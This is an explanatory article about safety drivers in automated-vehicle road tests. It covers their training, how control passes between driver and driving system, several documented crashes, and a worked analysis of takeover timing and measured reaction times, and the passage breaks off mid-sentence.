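# Safety drivers and automated vehicles in road tests: how control changes hands, and how company and driver priorities conflict

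## What a safety driver does in a road test

A safety driver is a trained person who rides in a test vehicle, supervises its automated driving system and takes control when the system fails. Companies also call this person an operator, test specialist or safety monitor. The *automated driving system* (the system) is the hardware and software that steer, accelerate and brake the vehicle while engaged. Developers need safety drivers because they test vehicles on public roads before the software can handle every situation that arises there. The driver is on board to prevent harm, but the company runs the test partly to find out how the system behaves in difficult situations, and a driver who takes over early cuts that observation short.

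Developers do much of their testing off public roads. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine practitioners at nine companies in six countries. They described testing in software simulation, on rigs that add real components, on closed proving grounds and on public roads, and returning to the earlier stages whenever the software changes. Simulation is cheap and physically safe, but shadows, reflections and unusual materials affect sensors in ways that are expensive or difficult to reproduce, and engineers struggle to write scenarios for situations nobody has anticipated. Proving-ground tests use the real vehicle and its sensors under controlled conditions. Public roads add other people and situations that the simulator may not contain.

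*Autonomous Shuttle Operation for Vulnerable Populations* (Zhong, Tian and colleagues, 2024) describes a 13-week shuttle pilot in the United States, largely from the operators' side. In cold weather, steam rose from manholes. The shuttle's lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, could register the steam as a solid object, and the shuttle would brake hard unnecessarily. In Oxfordshire, vegetation leaning into the carriageway impeded an automated minibus until somebody cut it back. *Experiences of the Safety Operator Role in the MultiCAV Project* (Flower, Calvert and Parkhurst, 2024) points out that ordinary bus drivers tend to brush through such growth.

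Many countries require a person on board to deal with surprises. German law requires a safety operator even in vehicles with software built for a high level of automation, according to *User Experience in Human-Machine Interaction* (2026). Under the British code of practice for trials, that person should be ready to take control throughout and have several years' experience with the class of vehicle, according to *Potential challenges facing persons-in-charge of automated buses* (Calvert, Parkin and colleagues, 2019). China required human supervision in every public road test, whatever the level of automation, when Chu, Zong and colleagues carried out the main interview study of the job, *Work with AI and Work for AI* (2023).

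"Level" here refers to a scale from 0 to 5 that SAE, an engineering standards body, uses to describe how a human and a machine share the driving. At Level 2, the human drives and must supervise constantly while the system assists. Tesla's Full Self-Driving is a Level 2 system, and *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) covers its owners. At Level 3, the system drives under certain conditions and hands control to the human when it can't handle a situation. At Level 4, the system does all the driving under specified conditions and, if it can't continue, brings the vehicle to a safe state, such as by pulling over.

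In a road test, the safety driver monitors the road at every level of automation. A finished Level 4 vehicle would not need anyone to watch the road while it stayed within the conditions it was designed for, but a prototype does, because the company is still testing whether it can cope alone. The drivers whom Chu and colleagues interviewed had worked with Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles, neither of which could handle everything on a public road. They had to judge continuously whether the system could manage the scene ahead, and take control before the danger arrived.

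### Terms for the passing of control

*Engagement* means switching the system on, so that control passes from the driver to the system. In a *takeover*, the driver takes back control by braking, accelerating, steering or pressing a button. *Disengagement* is broader and covers any end of automated driving, including one the system initiates.

A *takeover request* is a warning from the system that the driver should take control. *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (Ansar and Farooq, 2024) distinguishes mandatory takeovers, which the system initiates, from discretionary ones, which the driver initiates. A safety driver cannot count on a takeover request. The Level 4 vehicles in the Chinese study did not hand over control, so the driver had to notice the problem and act.

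Suppose a test car is closing on a parked van and the van's door begins to open. The *time budget* is the time from that first sign of a hazard to the last moment when a takeover can still prevent a collision. The *takeover threshold* is how likely a failure must seem before the driver acts. A driver with a low threshold takes over early and often, and brakes as soon as the door moves, while one with a high threshold waits to see whether the car slows. If the driver brakes at once, nobody sees what the car would have done, but engineers can try to estimate it with a *counterfactual simulation*, a computer replay of the event without the takeover.

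*Automation complacency* means checking an automated system less after seeing it work well for a long time. A better system may therefore be harder to supervise in one respect, because it gives the driver fewer reasons to keep checking.

### The main study

Chu and colleagues, based mainly at Tsinghua University in Beijing, published their study at CHI 2023, a conference on human-computer interaction. Two members of the team first visited a site and watched the work. Between March and July 2022, the team interviewed 26 safety drivers from eight Chinese companies, with two researchers speaking to each driver remotely for about an hour. Twenty-four were men. The drivers had done the job for between six months and five and a half years, 11 had worked for more than one company, and nine had left the work before being interviewed. The researchers transcribed the recordings and used thematic analysis,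 tagging passages with codes and grouping the codes into themes.

Interviews of this kind are good for learning what a job involves and poor for learning how common anything is. The team recruited through professional communities, social platforms, personal contacts and snowball sampling, in which existing participants lead researchers to further ones. It also sought out women and drivers from different companies on purpose. A count such as "21 of 26" therefore describes these 26 people, and nobody should read it as a rate for the occupation. (The counts have small slips as well. The text puts the youngest participant at 25, while the table lists three people aged 20 to 25, and the two disagree on how many held a bachelor's degree.)

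The evidence is also self-reported and was not checked against vehicle logs. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that the sensitivity of the work may have kept drivers from admitting lapses or criticising more freely. They interviewed no engineers or managers, so the companies' side of the conflict over takeover timing that some drivers reported comes entirely from current and former employees.

### Recruitment and training

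Most of the 26 participants had already driven for a living. Sixteen had worked on gig platforms, eight had driven taxis, three had driven trucks, and a few had been driving instructors or chauffeurs. Some had done more than one of these jobs. The group averaged 6.8 years of professional driving, including their time as safety drivers. Companies wanted experience, quick reactions and good habits. Participants believed that companies also favoured younger applicants, although the researchers found no solid evidence that younger people supervise better. Participants were often attracted by the steady wage. One man compared the job's insurance and housing fund favourably with gig work for DiDi, a Chinese ride-hailing platform. Many were also enthusiastic about the technology, though most knew little about it.

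Training lasted from a few weeks to some months, depending on the company. Classes covered basic concepts, rules of conduct, the controls, and what to do after an accident. Trainees then operated a vehicle beside a coach or senior driver, starting on a proving ground and working up to complicated city streets. They took theory and practical exams, and anyone who failed had to retrain or leave. One driver recalled three strict exams, which about half his group failed. This is only one driver's account of one company, but it suggests that at least some employers took selection seriously.

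The courses gave much less attention to how the system works. Most participants said their company offered no in-depth explanation, and one said the company considered safe driving enough. But a safety driver has to predict what the system will do next. Drivers said they learned this mainly on the road, when the system surprised them, and one said he needed about a year to get to know his vehicle.

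Bus companies have selected and trained safety drivers differently. For the Oxfordshire minibus, First Bus advertised on a depot noticeboard and screened its own drivers for experience, collisions in the previous five years and complaints from the public. The six it chose had a classroom session, then practised away from traffic and finally on the road. At a site in Linköping, Sweden, the shuttle manufacturers' course takes four days (Ahlström, Weidel and colleagues, 2025, *Exploring the operator experience in automated shuttles*). The trainees there already held bus licences, and the shuttles average about 13 km/h on a fixed route, so the short course does not necessarily mean lower standards than at the Chinese companies.

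### On the road

In the Chinese tests, a driver worked either alone or with one or more engineers. An engineer on board could attend to the software while the driver watched the road, but some drivers learned to enter commands, query databases and fix small faults because the engineer was too busy. Drivers usually spent no more than an hour at the wheel at a time. The Oxfordshire service mostly ran with two members of staff, one in the driving seat and the other helping that colleague and the passengers. On the first route, they swapped every hour or two. By the second route, most of the operators felt able to work without a colleague on board, and the company let them choose whether to do so.

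Drivers spend most of a shift supervising the vehicle. They watch both the traffic and the system's behaviour, try to predict the vehicle's next move, and take over when they expect a problem. The vehicle records each takeover, and engineers use the records to look for defects, so Chu and colleagues describe the takeover decision as a balance between safety and data quality. Drivers also report problems, and some collect data or maintain hardware. Reports don't always lead to a fix. One driver said he was satisfied when engineers fixed a fault within days, while another had reported a problem at one intersection several times and seen no change.

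The work can be hard on the body. Zhong and colleagues found operators sitting on a backup seat without a backrest. The screen that displayed satellite reception and sensor data was above their heads, so they could not easily read it while watching the road. Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries in three American cities in 2025, largely from hard braking. One of the injured drivers could not work for more than 150 days (Mogg, 2026, *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*, drawing on a TechCrunch investigation of workplace safety records).

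### Whether later studies agree

The later field studies deal mostly with shuttles and buses, which follow fixed routes and carry passengers. They support the Chinese findings on how drivers learn the job. The four operators in the American pilot learned where the shuttle had difficulty and took manual control beforehand. The Oxfordshire operators learned to anticipate heavy braking and swerves in the same way, and by then they took control more for the passengers' comfort and the timetable than for safety. Some of them had been frightened on their first runs in traffic, but the fear passed quickly.

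The accounts differ more on strain. Zhong and colleagues report significant stress from constant vigilance and from having to decide when to override the system. The Oxfordshire operators, whom Flower and colleagues interviewed towards the end of each of two service periods, largely enjoyed the work. Vehicle quality and crewing could explain some of the difference, but with four operators in one case and six in the other, the samples are too small for a close comparison.

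The drivers' self-reports seem least reliable on attention. Of the 26 Chinese drivers, 24 said that supervising took much more attention than driving by hand, and none of the six in Oxfordshire reported trouble concentrating. Yet Calvert and colleagues, reviewing earlier research on automation, had expected attention to be the primary challenge. Ahlström and colleagues measured attention by putting eye-tracking glasses on eight Swedish shuttle operators during the first and last hours of a shift. When a situation called for looking left, the operators did not do so 21% of the time. The figure was 38% for looking right and 58% for looking to the rear.

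Tiredness does not seem to be the main reason, since the same paper describes a two-month follow-up in which only 1% of shifts reached the researchers' threshold for sleepiness. The observations of where operators looked covered only eight people in slow shuttles, so they cannot establish how test drivers behave in city traffic. They still give good reason to doubt that a driver who feels attentive is checking everything that needs checking.

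### Where safety drivers still work

By late 2026, some fleets carried passengers with nobody at the wheel. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Boyd and colleagues, 2026) reports that Waymo had opened its robotaxis to the public in ten American cities by early that year. Tesla removed the safety monitors from some of its cars in Austin, although BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City* reports unconfirmed claims that monitors were following in other vehicles.

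The same companies may still use safety drivers elsewhere, particularly when they enter a new city. Waymo told The National that trained specialists were operating its cars in London ahead of a public launch (*Are driverless cars the answer to London's chaotic roads?*, 2026). New vehicles are also tested with safety drivers at first. Nuro supplies the driving system for a robotaxi that it is developing with Uber and the carmaker Lucid. It began testing the vehicle in the San Francisco Bay Area and Houston in December 2025, always with a safety operator in the driver's seat (Faisal, *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver*, 2026). California gave Nuro a permit for driverless tests of the vehicle in May 2026, making it one of six companies in the state with one. On 24 November, nearly a year after the supervised driving began, the partners announced the first Bay Area tests with an empty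 driver's seat (Moon, *Uber and Lucid start testing fully driverless rides for their robotaxis*, 2026).

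## How control passes from driver to system and back

On an ordinary test drive, control passes repeatedly between the driver and the system. The driver checks the vehicle, engages the system and supervises it, takes over if something looks wrong, steadies the car, and engages the system again when road conditions allow. The vehicle records each takeover. Problems can start at any of these steps, and several crashes have happened while control was being transferred.

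### Checks and engagement

Before a run, the driver has to know that the vehicle works and that the system can deal with the route and the weather. Engineers call the conditions for which they designed a system its *operational design domain*. It can be narrow. An automated shuttle that carried passengers in Las Vegas in 2017 and 2018 followed a mapped route with only right turns, and its state licence excluded fog, snow and ice, according to the NTSB's *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle, Las Vegas, Nevada* (2019). (The NTSB, or National Transportation Safety Board, investigates transport accidents in the United States.)

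A driver can check the tyres and sensors by walking round the car, but can't see a software fault that way. One of the Chinese drivers interviewed by Chu and colleagues took a car out after an engineer had repaired it remotely and told him it was fixed. The repair was faulty, and he almost hit an obstacle. Another driver said engineers gave only a rough description of a new software version and did not know when it might malfunction.

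The driver typically engages the system by pressing a button or moving a lever. The Las Vegas shuttle required two button presses on a hand-held controller, which makes accidental engagement less likely. The system then begins to steer, accelerate and brake. It has to use current information about the vehicle's position and speed and the traffic, because a command that was right a minute ago may now be dangerous.

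An old command of this sort reportedly caused a truck crash on Interstate 10 in Tucson, Arizona, on 6 April 2022. The truck had a driving system made by TuSimple, a San Diego company, and carried a safety driver and a test engineer. When they tried to engage the system, the truck veered left, crossed a lane of traffic and struck a concrete barrier. In a report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, TuSimple wrote that the computer unit had not been initialised and that nobody should have tried to activate the system. Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Looks into TuSimple Accident* (2022) quotes the report.

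According to an internal TuSimple document described in The Wall Street Journal's *Self-Driving Truck Accident Draws Attention to Safety at TuSimple* (2022), the self-driving system carried out a left-turn command that was two and a half minutes old because someone in the cab had not properly rebooted it. The software should have erased the command. At 65 mph, a truck covers about 4.4 km in that time.

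TuSimple at first blamed human error. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University told the newspaper that this was misleading because common safeguards would have prevented the crash. They said a safety driver should never be able to engage a system that isn't working properly, and the system should never allow so sharp a turn at that speed. They also said the truck should not respond to a command that is even a couple of hundredths of a second old (the truck travels about 60 cm in that time).

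Their argument is persuasive, because people make slips like skipping a reboot and a vehicle can check for them automatically. TuSimple later changed the software so that nobody could engage the system unless the computer was fully functional, and acknowledged that the computer system and the driver were both responsible, according to FreightWaves' *Feds close probe into TuSimple autonomous truck crash*. The driver's attempt to steer back limited the damage to a scuffed tyre, a damaged radar unit and contact with a body panel. TuSimple announced in March 2023 that the federal truck safety regulator had closed its investigation without penalties.

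### Supervision with the controls in reach

While the system drives, the driver keeps both hands near the wheel and a foot near the pedals. The Chinese companies asked their drivers to keep watching the road and deciding what to do, as though they were driving the car. A driver who does this already has a plan when a takeover is needed. The driver also has to know what is behind the car, because some of the Chinese cars drove so cautiously and stopped so readily that other vehicles might run into them. One driver said that novices did not always consider this enough.

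None of this helps if the driver can't reach the controls, as happened on a shuttle in Las Vegas on 8 November 2017, its first day of carrying the public. The shuttle, an Arma built by the French company Navya, had no steering wheel or pedals. Its attendant could drive it only with a hand-held controller, which was kept in an enclosed storage space at one end of the cabin.

A delivery truck was reversing into an alley ahead. According to Navya's incident report, which the NTSB checked against video, the shuttle detected the truck at 45 metres and began to slow at 30. The shuttle was about three metres from the truck and moving at less than 1 mph when the attendant pressed an emergency stop button. The truck kept moving, so the attendant and passengers waved and the attendant hit the window to get the truck driver's attention. Eleven seconds after the shuttle stopped, the truck's front tyre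 hit it, but nobody was hurt.

The shuttle had stopped three metres from an obstacle, as Navya had programmed it to do. The emergency stop only turned off the motor and applied the brakes. The attendant needed to reverse or sound the horn, and the horn button was on the controller. He told investigators that he had considered switching to manual mode but had very little time, and that manual mode was not meant for emergencies. Keolis, the company that ran the shuttle, had the same policy.

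Yet when Keolis applied to import the shuttle, it had told NHTSA that trained drivers would be placed where they could take control if needed. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the truck driver's reversing and his expectation that the shuttle would stop far enough away. It listed as a contributing factor that the attendant was not in a position to take manual control. Keolis then told its attendants to take out the controller at the start of each trip and keep it available. The attendant may not have been able to back the shuttle clear in eleven seconds, but he could surely have used the horn.

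### Four ways in which automated driving ends

Safety drivers spend most of their work preparing for an unrequested takeover, in which the driver sees or suspects a problem and brakes, accelerates or steers without any warning from the system. If the driver misses the problem, the system carries on. The driver may also take over when nothing was wrong and make a manoeuvre that the traffic did not require.

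A Level 3 system, such as those in the Chinese study, can also issue a takeover request. The request may come too late, or the driver may not notice it. More fundamentally, the system can issue a request only if it detects a problem. If it misclassifies a solid object as a shadow, it may continue as normal, and the driver gets no warning.

A Level 4 system instead brings the vehicle to a safe state, which may be a complete stop. Nevada law calls this state a "minimal risk condition". The system keeps driving until the vehicle reaches that state, so the driver has to judge whether the manoeuvre is safe and whether to interrupt it.

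A system can also shut down abruptly. Mogg, citing a TechCrunch investigation, reports that test drivers for Zoox, a robotaxi developer, have experienced what the company calls "nogo" events, in which an internal problem shuts down the autonomous systems completely. The vehicle has sometimes stopped suddenly as a result. A sudden stop may be the best available response when a computer fails, but it leaves the vehicle stationary in traffic, possibly in the wrong place, as in Las Vegas. The driver, who had no part in the decision, must then deal with whatever is approaching.

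### How the vehicle detects a takeover

The vehicle has to detect a takeover from the steering wheel and pedals, because a driver who grabs the wheel in a hurry does not press a button first. A torque sensor in the steering column can measure how hard the driver is twisting the wheel against the motor that turns it. A position sensor shows how far the accelerator has moved, and a switch or pressure sensor shows braking. Software compares each reading with a threshold, and may require the reading to stay past it for a fraction of a second so that a jolt doesn't count as a takeover. A button gives a clearer signal, but the driver has to find it with a free hand.

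Suppose a system switches off when the driver applies three newton-metres of torque to the steering wheel for a tenth of a second (these figures are invented for illustration). If engineers lower the threshold to one newton-metre, a pothole or the weight of a resting hand may end automated driving without the driver intending it. If they raise it to eight, a driver who swerves to avoid a cyclist has to push harder against the steering motor before the system switches off. Requiring the force to last longer filters out more jolts but delays every intentional takeover. Safety drivers keep their hands and feet close to the controls, so engineers can't assume that every touch is deliberate.

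In June 2018, a safety driver seems to have turned off the self-driving software in a Waymo test minivan unintentionally. He was the only safety driver in the minivan, which was on a freeway in Mountain View, California, and he appeared to doze off after about an hour. His foot touched the accelerator, which turned off the software. A bell signalled that the car was in manual mode, and a second audio alert followed, but he responded to neither. With nobody steering, the minivan hit the median. He woke, turned round and drove back to the office.

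That account comes from Quartz's *Waymo's self-driving car crashed because its human driver fell asleep*, which relays a report by the news site The Information based on unnamed sources. Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Self-Driving Car Crashed After Driver Dozed Off Back In June* attributes the dozing to sources who claimed to have seen video from the car, and the detail about the pedal to others familiar with the incident. Waymo reported moderate damage to the tyre and bumper, and afterwards put two drivers in each car on night shifts.

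If the account is right, the pedal sensor may have worked. Switching off at a touch of the pedal suits an alert driver, who gets control at once. The danger came from treating a foot on the pedal as proof that somebody was ready to steer. A system could instead keep steering, or slow to a stop, until it detected hands on the wheel. But that would need another sensor and threshold, and if the sensor missed the driver's grip, the car would resist a driver who wanted control.

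TuSimple's drivers complained of the opposite fault. People familiar with the matter told The Wall Street Journal that turning the steering wheel did not always switch off the system, and that managers dismissed the drivers' concerns. A company spokesman replied that TuSimple actively sought and reviewed employees' safety concerns. The sources did not identify the cause, but a threshold set too high, a broken sensor or a software error could have produced the fault. Whatever the cause, the standard way of taking control may fail when the driver needs it.

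### Complete and shared control

For 23 of the 26 drivers whom Chu and colleagues interviewed, a takeover switched the system off completely. This has a large practical advantage, because the system then no longer affects the steering or the speed. But the driver must take over both at once, so someone who only wanted to brake a little sooner also has to steer.

Designers can soften this change by letting the driver and the system share control for a time. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2021), in *Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy*, tested such a design with 32 people in a driving simulator. The simulated car gave equal weight to the driver and to an automated model, so that

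command to the car = 0.5 × driver's input + 0.5 × model's input.

If the driver turned the wheel by 20 degrees and the model's output was 10, the car received 15. The model was based on the recorded steering and pedal movements of a person with more than ten years' driving experience. At each moment, the software found the point in the recording closest to the car's current state and used the experienced driver's inputs from that point.

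Participants followed another car through a misty town. The automation failed twice in each drive, and each time it issued a takeover request and the car ahead braked very hard. The car braked one second after the request in the ordinary case and at the same moment as the request in the urgent case. The researchers measured the smallest *time to collision*, which is how long the two cars would take to collide if both kept their current speeds. On average, this minimum was larger with shared control in both cases (p = 0.024 and p = 0.044). Shared control made no significant difference to how long drivers spent dangerously close to the car ahead.

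Drivers generally braked later under shared control, perhaps because they felt the car already helping. In the urgent case, 26 of the 32 drivers gained more than 0.2 seconds of margin compared with a complete takeover, five saw little change and one did clearly worse. Several drivers still crashed with shared control on, but since only one did clearly worse, most of them must have come close to crashing without the help too.

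These results don't carry over easily to road tests. The participants were 22 to 34 years old, with an average of 3.4 years' driving experience, and they had about five minutes to get used to the simulator. More importantly, the automated half of the command was a recording of competent driving, whereas a safety driver takes over because the system may be doing something wrong. If the system steers towards a cyclist and the driver steers away, equal blending still applies half of the system's mistaken command. Shared control looks useful when the system is sound and the person needs time to adjust, but much less suitable for a prototype whose decisions are being tested.

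### Steadying the car

After a complete takeover, the driver has to choose a speed and a path and keep the car stable. Eriksson (2017), in *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, notes that earlier research had found that drivers exposed to automation reacted more slowly, and that workload rose suddenly when the task changed. A safety driver who has been following the traffic closely should cope better than a car owner who has looked away, but must still switch from monitoring the system to driving the car.

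A takeover can go wrong even when the driver is awake and reacts quickly. In Mountain View in October 2018, a Waymo test car was travelling at about 21 mph in the middle of three lanes when a car on its left began to move across to get round a truck. Waymo (2018) told the California Department of Motor Vehicles that the test driver took manual control "out of an abundance of caution" and began changing into the lane on the right. A motorcycle was coming up from behind at about 28 mph. According to Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018), it had just moved into that lane to pass, the driver did not see it, and the test car's rear bumper struck it. The motorcyclist was injured.

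The driver noticed a real hazard and acted fast, but didn't check the lane the car was about to enter. Braking in a straight line leaves fewer new places to check than swerving does, though it still requires a glance behind. The driver has very little time to compare the two, and the better choice can change while the driver's foot is moving.

### Recording and re-engagement

The vehicle's log of a takeover can show when the brake moved and when the system switched off, but the two may happen almost together, which makes it harder to determine who caused what. One Chinese driver pointed out that people instinctively take control just before a crash, which can make it hard to tell whether they helped to cause it.

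Crash reports reduce these events to simple categories. California's form has one box for autonomous mode and one for conventional mode, and Waymo ticked "conventional" for the motorcycle collision. In a later filing, Waymo (2024) described an oncoming SUV that hit a test car standing at a red light. The test driver had switched to manual mode just before the impact, so the company recorded that the system was not engaged and that a person was operating the car. This is accurate, but a reader who saw only the category might think the driver's handling contributed to the crash.

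Another report describes a similar sequence but lists the system as engaged. According to a third-party copy of data from NHTSA (2026), Waymo's test driver switched to manual, braked and steered to the right before a car struck the front of the vehicle in San Francisco in June 2026. Anyone counting crashes by mode therefore also needs to read the narrative and check how long before impact control changed hands.

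Before re-engaging the system, the driver has to bring the vehicle back to a situation it can handle. The Las Vegas shuttle could not leave its mapped path, even to get round a parked vehicle, so its attendant had to steer round the obstacle with the controller and return to the path before restarting automated driving. On an open road the condition is less definite, and the driver must judge whether the car is steady and the original hazard has gone. A takeover does not fix the software, which may well misread the next parked van if it misread the last one. The first seconds after re-engagement therefore need at least as much attention as the seconds before the takeover.

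### When a remote operator drives

Control can also pass to someone outside the vehicle. Most robotaxi companies use remote staff to advise the driving software, but Tesla also lets its remote staff drive. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, citing TechCrunch, describes two crashes in Austin, Texas, with a remote operator driving. In the first, in July 2025, the operator took over after the safety monitor asked for help, then sped up, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence. In the second, in January 2026, an operator drove into a temporary barricade at a construction site at about 9 mph. Neither car had passengers.

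Remote driving adds a delay between what the cameras record and how the car responds. At 9 mph, a car moves two metres in half a second. Navya's control centre in France was technically able to drive the Las Vegas shuttle, but the company did not do this because the network delay would have made it unsafe, according to the NTSB. The delay within one country may be much shorter, and the descriptions of the Austin crashes do not show that delay contributed to them.

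According to Engadget, the monitor was behind the wheel in both crashes. The steering wheel and both pedals would ordinarily be within reach from that seat, but not from the passenger seat. Even so, a monitor who has just asked for help has a reason to let the remote operator drive, and may take a second or two to realise that the operator is making a mistake. It is unclear whether either monitor tried to brake, or whether the car would have given that braking priority over the remote operator's commands.

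## When to take over: the time available and the cost of error

A safety driver who takes over without a takeover request must first decide whether the system is going to fail, while a driver who receives a request already knows that something is wrong and only has to act. The clearest evidence of failure would be the car not braking when it should, but by the time the driver notices this, there may not be enough road left to stop. The driver therefore often has to act before the system has done anything wrong.

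### A worked example

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) on a straight road with the system engaged, and a stationary obstacle comes into view 60 metres ahead. If nobody brakes, the car will reach it in 4.0 seconds. (The figures are illustrative.)

A car travelling at speed v and braking at a steady rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. If the car is travelling at 15 m/s towards an obstacle 60 metres away, comfortable braking at 3 m/s² takes 37.5 metres, so the system must start braking within 22.5 metres, or 1.5 seconds. Emergency braking at 6 m/s² takes only 18.75 metres and can start as late as 2.75 seconds, which is therefore the time budget.

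| Time after the obstacle appears | Event |
|---|---|
| 1.25 s | Last moment to decide, for a driver who needs 1.5 s to react |
| 1.5 s | The system is due to start comfortable braking |
| 1.75 s | Last moment to decide, for a driver who needs 1.0 s to react |
| 2.75 s | Last moment for emergency braking to start |
| 4.0 s | The car reaches the obstacle if nobody brakes |

A driver who needs 1.0 second to react has 0.25 seconds in which to notice that the system hasn't braked. In that time, a car braking at 3 m/s² slows by 0.75 m/s and ends up 9 cm behind where it would have been without braking. The driver could hardly see that difference and would have to feel whether the car was slowing. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds has to decide whether to take over before the system is due to brake.

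A car that hasn't braked by 1.75 seconds may still be working properly. If its engineers had set it to brake at 4 m/s², it would start at about 2.1 seconds and still stop in time. Until then, it would behave like a car that had failed to detect the obstacle. A driver who takes over at 1.75 seconds may therefore interrupt a system that is working properly, but waiting may leave too little time to stop if the car has missed the obstacle. If emergency braking starts half a second after the last safe moment, the car hits the obstacle at about 34 km/h.

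### The general margin

The same reasoning gives the driver's margin at any speed:

margin = (v/2)(1/a_comfort − 1/a_emergency) − t_reaction

Here a_comfort is the system's normal braking rate, a_emergency is the rate at which the driver can brake in an emergency, and t_reaction is the time the driver needs between deciding and braking. The first part of the formula is the time between when the system should brake and the last moment for emergency braking. In the example, this is 7.5 × (1/3 − 1/6) = 1.25 seconds, and subtracting a reaction time of 1.0 second leaves a margin of 0.25 seconds. A negative margin means the driver has to decide before the system is due to brake.

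The distance to the obstacle does not appear in the formula. A driver who sees the obstacle sooner has more time to prepare, but no more time to watch whether the system brakes. The margin depends on speed. With the same braking rates and a reaction time of 1.0 second, it is 1.5 seconds at 30 m/s and zero at 12 m/s (43 km/h). Below that speed, the driver has to decide in advance. A city test driver therefore has less opportunity to wait for the system to act, though this doesn't make slow traffic more dangerous, since impacts are gentler.

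A system that brakes gently helps the driver because it has to start braking earlier. If the car in the example normally braked at 2 m/s², the margin would be 1.5 seconds. On a wet road where emergency braking reached only 4 m/s², a system set to brake at 3 m/s² would leave a margin of about −0.4 seconds.

The formula is an illustration, and several of its assumptions make the driver's task look easier than it is. It assumes a stationary obstacle straight ahead, a car that holds its speed until somebody brakes, a driver who knows exactly when the system should brake, and brakes that reach full force at once. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) models drivers' braking with a vehicle response lag of 0.3 seconds, which is longer than the whole margin in the example. However, a real driver may be able to steer round the obstacle.

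Wang and Zhou's data also give some idea of how hard people brake. They collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 ordinary drivers of cars with Level 2 assistance. In 323 of the safety-critical cases they reviewed by hand, the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead. The median peak braking in those cases was 3.3 m/s², and only 17% of drivers exceeded 5 m/s². Some drivers probably did not need to brake harder, so these figures do not show how hard they could have braked. But a safety driver who reached only 5 m/s² in the worked example would have no margin left.

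The danger often grows for a while after a takeover. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 cases in which the car was still gaining on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of them, the smallest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch to manual control than in the five seconds before it. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch.

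### Measured takeover times

Researchers have measured takeover times in many experiments, but mostly after a takeover request. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on the subject and defines takeover time as the time from the request to the driver's first deliberate input, such as pressing the brake pedal past 10% of its travel.

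The review cites an analysis by Zhang and colleagues of 520 cases from the literature, in which the average takeover time was 2.72 seconds. The averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Much of this variation comes from the situation. In one experiment, young drivers with no other task took an average of 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 in heavy traffic. *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) reports that drivers in a simulator responded faster and more steadily to a crash scene than to a pedestrian, and that the type of hazard affected their driving more than a secondary task did.

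Averages also conceal slow responses. Most drivers respond fairly quickly and a few take much longer, so a time budget based on the average is too short for the slowest. The reviewed experiments that recommended a time budget generally allowed for this. Liang and colleagues calculated that ten of them recommended about 8.7 seconds on average, of which the driver's response took 2.65. (They count the budget up to the point where the car would reach the hazard, so the comparable figure in the worked example is 4.0 seconds.)

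Takeovers on the road look faster. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from manufacturers' reports of 1,143 takeovers. They see the difference between this and 2.72 seconds as evidence that times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators. But the people and the task probably differed too, because a company's test driver is supposed to be watching the road, while many experimental participants were reading, watching a video or talking on the phone.

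Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, used California's early test reports to analyse 652 system failures in cars that Google and Mercedes-Benz tested in 2014 and 2015. The drivers took control in an average of 0.83 seconds at Google and 0.84 at Mercedes-Benz, so the 1.0 second in the worked example looks reasonable. The standard deviation at Mercedes-Benz was 0.90 seconds, more than the average, so some responses must have been much slower.

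Under California's rules, the companies measured these times from the moment the car alerted the driver. The figures therefore leave out the time a driver needs to notice a problem without an alert, which may be the larger part of the reaction time in an unprompted takeover. Other companies reported only upper limits such as "less than one second", which Dixit and colleagues could not use. Reaction times rose slightly as each company's cars covered more miles. Dixit and colleagues attribute this to growing trust, but the correlations were weak (0.12 and 0.16) and the reports do not show what the drivers thought.

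Even a car that issues takeover requests may do so too late to help. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests of two real vehicles whose lane-keeping reached its limits. One car issued its request an average of 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. Both intervals are shorter than the average response time of the Californian test drivers, so anyone supervising these cars would need to act without waiting for the request.

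### Takeovers without a request

*The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (Pipkorn, 2022) describes a test-track experiment in Sweden that came closer to the safety driver's problem. Each of 76 people supervised a car for 30 minutes as it followed another vehicle. They believed the car was steering itself, but a hidden driver was controlling it from the back seat. The vehicle in front then changed lanes and revealed a rubbish bag or an inflatable car on the road. The test car did not warn the participants or avoid the object.

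*The automation effect* (Pipkorn, 2020) found that one third of participants responded late or not at all to an object in the car's path and crashed. Participants who had to keep their hands on the wheel crashed as often as those who didn't have to, and started steering no sooner. Everyone who crashed had high trust in the system. In a later experiment with the same hazard, the car issued a takeover request 9 or 18 seconds before it would have reached the object, and nobody crashed.

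This suggests that the participants who crashed were slow to decide rather than to move. Having their hands on the wheel saved them a movement but did not help them realise that the car wasn't going to steer. The participants were Volvo Cars employees, and none worked as test drivers. A trained safety driver who has seen the system fail should do better, though the experiment can't show by how much.

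Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, studied the same problem in a simulator. Participants supervised a car on a bend, and in every 15-second trial, the steering developed a fault without any warning. The faults ranged from slight to severe. If T is the time the car would take to leave the lane after the fault began, the average response was roughly

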